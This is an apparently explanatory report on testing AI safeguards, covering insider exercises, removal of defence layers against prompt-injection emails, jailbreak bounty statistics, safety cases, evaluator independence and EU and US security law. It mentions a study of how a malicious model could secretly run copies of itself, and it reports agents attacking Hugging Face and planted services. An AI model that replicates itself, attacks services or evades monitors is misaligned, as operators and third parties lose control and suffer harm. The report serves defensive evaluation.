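An exercise to test defences against insiders should start with a valid employee account. A tester with a clerk's account could try to open a dummy customer's record when that customer has not made an enquiry. Another tester, with a gateway administrator's account, could try to send a refund to a test account and delete the evidence. The people who read the logs should not know the date of the exercise, but a few senior managers should, so that nobody reports it to the police. If a clerk approves the false refund, the bank should treat this as a weakness in the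 process rather than the clerk's fault, or staff will hide such mistakes next time.

Developers may publish little about these exercises even when they publish detailed jailbreak results. OpenAI's system card for Astra mentions an insider-risk programme and automated tests of its sandboxes, but its section on security controls gives no results for either. A related exercise at Anthropic, part of a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concerned AI agents instead of employees. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes how a tester spent three weeks inside the company working out how a malicious model could start running copies of itself undetected.

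### Switching off one layer at a time

Testing by removal shows what each layer contributes. The bank makes a copy of its system with dummy accounts, switches off one layer, repeats the same attacks and records what the other layers catch and how quickly. Suppose it sends 1,000 emails with planted instructions and gets these invented results:

| Switched off | Wrongful refunds | Time until staff notice |
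|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 10 minutes |
| Email detector A | 2 | 10 minutes |
| Email detector B | 2 | 10 minutes |
| Both email detectors | 15 | 10 minutes |
| Check for a duplicate charge | 60 | 10 minutes |
| Alarm on unusual refunds | 2 | 3 days |

Each detector looks useless when the bank removes only that one, because the other catches the same attacks. Removing both shows that the bank needs one of them. The alarm prevents no refunds, but without it a fraud could continue for three days. With six layers, the bank would need six tests to remove each layer once and another 15 to remove every pair.

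Repeating the same attacks after a layer is removed can make the remaining layers look better than they are, because a real attacker who found the layer missing would change tactics. The bank should also let its testers adapt their attacks to each reduced version.

Some published results compare a system with and without one layer. Anthropic reported that its first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. OpenAI tested its agents on difficult workplace tasks with and without written rules about when to ask the user for approval. The rules cut the rate of harm, such as unauthorised payments, from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. These tests concerned the agents' own errors, not attacks, but they show that a layer can become less useful when another improves. The bank should therefore repeat its removal tests whenever it changes the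 model.

### What no successful attacks can prove

If testers make n independent attempts and none succeeds, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the true success rate p with 95% confidence. It comes from finding the rate at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If 300 attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below about 1%. To show that it is below 0.01%, the bank would need 30,000 attempts that all fail.

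The limit applies only to attacks like the ones the testers tried. If they tried 300 versions of one email, they have learned little about other emails, and the attempts were not independent. In one test, Astra never attacked two services that OpenAI had planted as temptations, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a similar warning that this result was limited evidence about other tasks.

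When attackers can reuse one success, the rule also makes a defence look safer than it is. Anthropic's first bounty can be treated as 183 trials, one for each participant, which gives an upper limit of about 1.6%. At that rate, up to five or six of the 339 people in the later challenge might have found a universal jailbreak even if nothing had changed. The calculation is rough because participants differed in skill and effort, but it shows that the first result was weaker evidence than 3,000 hours of failure might suggest.

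If 1,000 attackers each have a 0.1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, at least one probably will, and the others can then reuse it. Testers should therefore report how long it took to find the first reusable attack and how quickly the developer could block it.

### From test results to a safety case

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers take five steps:

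1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what they assume.
2. List the safeguards, including those that control access and those that keep the others working.
3. Gather evidence from attacks on single safeguards and on all of them together, and have outsiders either collect or check it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks can appear after release.
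5. Decide whether the evidence is sufficient, and share the reasoning with outside reviewers.

The principles cover misuse of a model by its users, but not theft of the model. The fifth step can be a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case divides one main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote one for an imaginary developer whose assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The main claim is that the expected harm stays below a chosen threshold. To support it, expert attackers work through a set of harmful requests while the developer records how long they spend getting past the safeguards. The time a novice would need to get answers to r requests is then:

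time = r ÷ Q + E(r)

Suppose a project needs 100 requests and a novice would make five a day to an unprotected model. The project would take 20 days without safeguards, or 80 if evading them adds 60 days. Experts estimate how many people would persist that long, so the argument for the safeguards does not require them to stop every attack.

The developer tests account bans separately, because constant bans would interrupt the expert attackers and make the results erratic. The attackers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them each time it would have banned them. For each of these bans, it adds to their working time the hours that a second team needed to get round its identity checks. With three bans and five hours to replace each account, 40 hours of work would count as 55.

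Clymer and colleagues also simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated the safeguards. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, so a developer that could repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would act in time. If an attacker could cause the harm within days, a one-month response would be too slow. Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain numbers, but argue that it is generally more helpful than no model.

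Their example would need more work to cover suppliers and insiders. They dismiss poisoned training data because nobody who could poison the model would want to help novices. They also argue that nobody outside the developer is likely to remove the safeguards, which leaves out the developer's own staff. If the bank wrote a safety case, it would need separate claims about its administrators and its gateway, with evidence from exercises in which the attacker starts with inside access.

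### Who controls the tests?

Developers often choose the testers, the access they get and the definition of a successful attack. They may also control what the testers publish. METR (2026) disclosed that its report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that, as of 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over outside evaluators.

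Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports and said that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Both companies worry that outside staff could take trade secrets to a rival.

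Redactions do not always weaken a report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, it leaves out nothing important to its conclusions. Readers cannot judge a redaction themselves, so they depend on the evaluator being free to say whether anything important was left out.

Payment can also compromise an evaluator's independence. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator (one that works inside the company). *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, published by Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and already had a business partnership with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

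Independent testing would not solve every problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results apply outside the settings tested. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic warned in November that refusal rates and single-prompt tests can miss risks that appear as a conversation develops. OpenAI defends outside assessments in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) as a way to check its claims and find its blind spots. Even an imperfect outside test can do that if the evaluators can choose what to test.

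### What outside evaluators could examine in 2026

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to those models' raw reasoning. For its June test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR also received a version without the usual refusals.

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit went to OpenAI to investigate. They had a total of six days on site, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers.

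In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In November the company announced agreements with four organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms:

| Evaluator | Task | What it can examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | It can publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or other evidence proves it |
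| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | The scope is narrower than METR proposed |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Selected models, the tests, their results and safety-case documents | It has six weeks and cannot publish results about internal-only models |
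| Goodfire | Analyse what happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

All four tasks concern how OpenAI's models behave and how well the company can detect misbehaviour. None is described as a test of the whole defence against a customer, a compromised supplier or a dishonest employee. thezvi points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

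Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Talking to employees could reveal a safeguard that staff routinely bypass, which an evaluator who saw only models and test results might miss. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

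## What do standards and laws require?

Companies can choose most of their controls against outsiders, compromised suppliers and insiders. The EU's AI Act and three US state laws impose some security duties, mainly on companies that build high-risk systems or the most capable models. Standards bodies have written advice for many more organisations, but nobody has to follow it unless another law or a contract requires it.

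### Which texts are binding?

The AI Act contains two main security duties. Article 15 covers high-risk systems, such as software that scores people's creditworthiness, but probably not the bank's refund assistant. Article 55 covers developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. These developers must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

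The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how developers can meet the Article 55 duty. Signing it is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the code may still shape what other countries expect of leading developers.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is writing two guides. The first, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), lists security goals for organisations that use AI and proposes a priority for each. The second is a series of overlays, each of which selects controls from NIST's general security catalogue and explains how to apply them to a particular kind of AI system.

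The European standards body ETSI has published EN 304 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI. It is based on the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025).

| Text | Binding? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes | Applies from December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | Has applied since August 2025 |
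| EU Code of Practice | No | Published in July 2025 |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | No | Preliminary draft |
| NIST control overlays | No | Outline of the first overlay |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | No | Published |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes | Requires independent audits from 2028 |

Both NIST guides now have new names, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page shows that the agency is still reviewing comments on the first draft, although it held three further working sessions in April and May.

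The overlays appear to be late. NIST (2026) planned to publish the first one as a draft by the end of June and finish the series in 2027, if it had the resources. In October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still contained only an outline from January. That outline covers predictive AI, such as software that forecasts when a machine will break down. Advice on AI agents, which the bank needs more, is due in the last volume.

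### Rules against outsiders

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change how they behave. Developers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. These measures largely overlap with preventing, detecting, containing and recovering from attacks, but the law lets developers choose the controls.

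The article covers inputs designed to make a model err, which could include an email with planted instructions, but it does not mention prompt injection. The UK government lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software.

The Code of Practice calls for the most capable models to have safeguards that are "sufficiently robust" against attacks such as jailbreaks. Its examples are filtering inputs and outputs, training models to refuse harmful requests, and limiting access to vetted users, but developers can choose other methods. Developers must also test their safeguards under attack and consider whether anyone has bypassed or disabled them.

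Voluntary advice adds some detail. Megas and colleagues give top priority to monitoring AI systems' inputs and outputs. The overlay outline includes a control against outsiders extracting training data from a model's answers, and suggests regular tests for this.

None of these texts sets a maximum attack success rate or a number of attempts a system should withstand. Article 15 requires a developer to state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but not how often attacks succeed. A customer could therefore learn that a credit-scoring system is 95% accurate without learning that an attacker can change its answer in three tries. The article does call on the Commission to encourage better ways of measuring robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the security provisions of Articles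 15 and 55.

### Rules against compromised suppliers

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers poisoned training data and tampered models that a developer builds on. It does not mention packages, gateways or build systems. A company that ran a malicious release of LiteLLM inside a high-risk system might have breached the general duty to resist attacks, but the article does not specifically require companies to pin versions or check build records. Banks in the EU also have duties concerning their technology suppliers under the Digital Operational Resilience Act.

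The Code of Practice covers suppliers only briefly. Its security appendix tells developers to look for signs of tampering in training data, install software updates and review any software that can reach a model's weights. It does not require signatures, pinned versions or a bill of materials. A developer could therefore take every measure on the list and still miss an altered package in its training software.

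The voluntary texts are more useful here. Megas and colleagues advise organisations to:

- give the origin of data as much weight as the origin of software and hardware
- use a bill of materials for AI components
- log requests to outside AI services and the responses

The UK government code calls for due diligence on suppliers, and the overlay outline lists provenance among the controls NIST may add. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and the Oxford researchers give broadly the same advice.

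For many supply-chain goals, Megas and colleagues say only that standard cybersecurity practices apply. This advice fits the LiteLLM case, where the main mistakes had little to do with AI.

### Rules against insiders

The phrase "unauthorised third parties" in Article 15 does not easily fit an employee with a valid login. A court might interpret it more broadly, and the duty to prevent data poisoning applies no matter who does the poisoning. But the article does not explicitly require developers to divide authority among their staff.

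The Code of Practice is much clearer. Each developer has to define a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders. AI Lab Watch wanted OpenAI to make this kind of statement. The code also lists measures that apply to a developer's own staff:

- background checks on employees and contractors who could reach unreleased weights
- training in how to recognise and report insider threats
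- a register of every device and location that holds the weights, with alerts if somebody copies them to an unmanaged device
- a review, at least every six months, of which people and programs may use the weights
- periodic tests of staff integrity

The code treats AI models as possible insiders too, and recommends sandboxes to stop a model from copying itself out.

But the security appendix does not include two-person approval, the most direct way to stop one employee from taking the weights. Background checks are a weaker protection, and a check at hiring would probably not have stopped Linwei Ding at Google.

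The code's security commitment also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief could download the better model instead, but less sense for sabotage, because customers may depend on the weaker model and an employee could still plant a backdoor in it.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". This covers tampering as well as theft, whereas RAND's five levels cover only theft. But the law does not specify how strong the protection must be, and developers must report stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

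New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law, so its security duty also centres on a plan that the developer writes for itself. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, unless danger is imminent. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits. These audits will reveal more about security if the auditors test the controls instead of only reading the company's documents.

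These state laws concern developers, so they do little about a bank clerk who looks up a neighbour. Privacy law may forbid the search, but the advice on preventing it is mostly voluntary. Megas and colleagues give top priority to access rules based on least privilege and separation of duties. They also recommend monitoring how staff use AI tools for harmful activity or the sharing of sensitive data. The overlay outline applies least privilege to AI agents as well as people, and suggests that programs not share accounts.

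### Independence, insiders and inspection

| Text | Requires independent layers? | Names insiders? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | No | No | Usually the developer, with national authorities able to investigate |
| EU Code of Practice | No | Yes | The EU's AI Office, mainly from the developer's reports |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | No, but it includes separation of duties | Covers monitoring of staff | Nobody, unless a contract or another rule requires it |
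| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, as "internal parties" | The state's attorney general |

None of the four requires independent layers. Article 15 mentions redundancy, such as a backup system, as one way to cope with faults, but an identical backup gives little protection against a deliberate attack. A more useful rule would be that no single account may disable both a safeguard and the log that records the change. An inspector could test this in an afternoon, and the test would have exposed the weakness that let one stolen token defeat several of LiteLLM's safeguards.

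Under the Code of Practice, a developer sends the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The developer updates the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. Each report must describe the developer's security measures and explain how they meet its Security Goal. It can cite RAND's levels as a benchmark.

The AI Office therefore learns a lot about what a developer claims, but may have little independent evidence about security. The code calls for outside security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the developer probably decides whether it is. The rules on testing a model's dangerous abilities are stricter. Developers need outside evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or they have searched and found nobody qualified.

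The code also bars developers from retaliating against independent evaluators who test released models and follow the developer's disclosure procedure. The developer can usually delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. Such a limit could matter in cases like METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which needed OpenAI's approval.

### Fixed rules or flexible goals?

Fixed rules are easier to check than broad requirements. An inspector can see whether a company keeps a register of its model weights or requires a second approver, but may argue with the company for months about whether its protection is "adequate". Fixed rules also stop a company from setting itself an easy target. In California, a developer can be penalised for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less.

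Flexible goals work better than specific requirements when circumstances change. If a law in 2024 had required a particular prompt injection detector, companies might still have to run one that adaptive attackers beat nine times out of ten. Flexible goals also allow for differences between organisations, since a two-person rule is easy for a large developer but hard for a firm with one administrator. NIST says organisations can use "as many – or as few" suggestions from its overlays as suit them, which is sensible for voluntary advice but would leave a regulator with nothing to enforce.

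A fixed list can also encourage companies to add controls without checking whether they work together. LiteLLM would have done well on most checklists before the October attack.

The Code of Practice lists security measures and gives a purpose for each, such as preventing unauthorised copying of a model's weights. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose, but must justify the change to the AI Office.

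This is a reasonable compromise, though some controls need less flexibility than others. Cancelling leaked keys, limiting permissions and keeping logs out of administrators' reach were good practice long before chatbots, so lawmakers could require them directly. Classifiers and backdoor scanners change too quickly for that, so a duty to test them regularly against adaptive attackers would probably stay useful longer than a rule naming a particular product.

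### Enforcement so far

Much of this law is too new to have produced cases. Article 15 does not yet apply, New York's law starts in January 2027 and the Illinois audits begin in January 2028. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, and California's attorney general has been able to seek penalties since January 2026. As of December 2026, no fine for weak model security seems to have been made public under either law. The AI Office may have asked for changes in private, since developers' reports to it can be confidential.

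The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum EU fine would be about $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

Older laws have done more against insiders. Prosecutors used trade-secret law against Ding, and brought charges such as stalking and unlawful use of computers against police officers who misused licence-plate cameras. These prosecutions punish individuals after the harm is done, and do not require the employer to show that it had limited their access or checked its logs.
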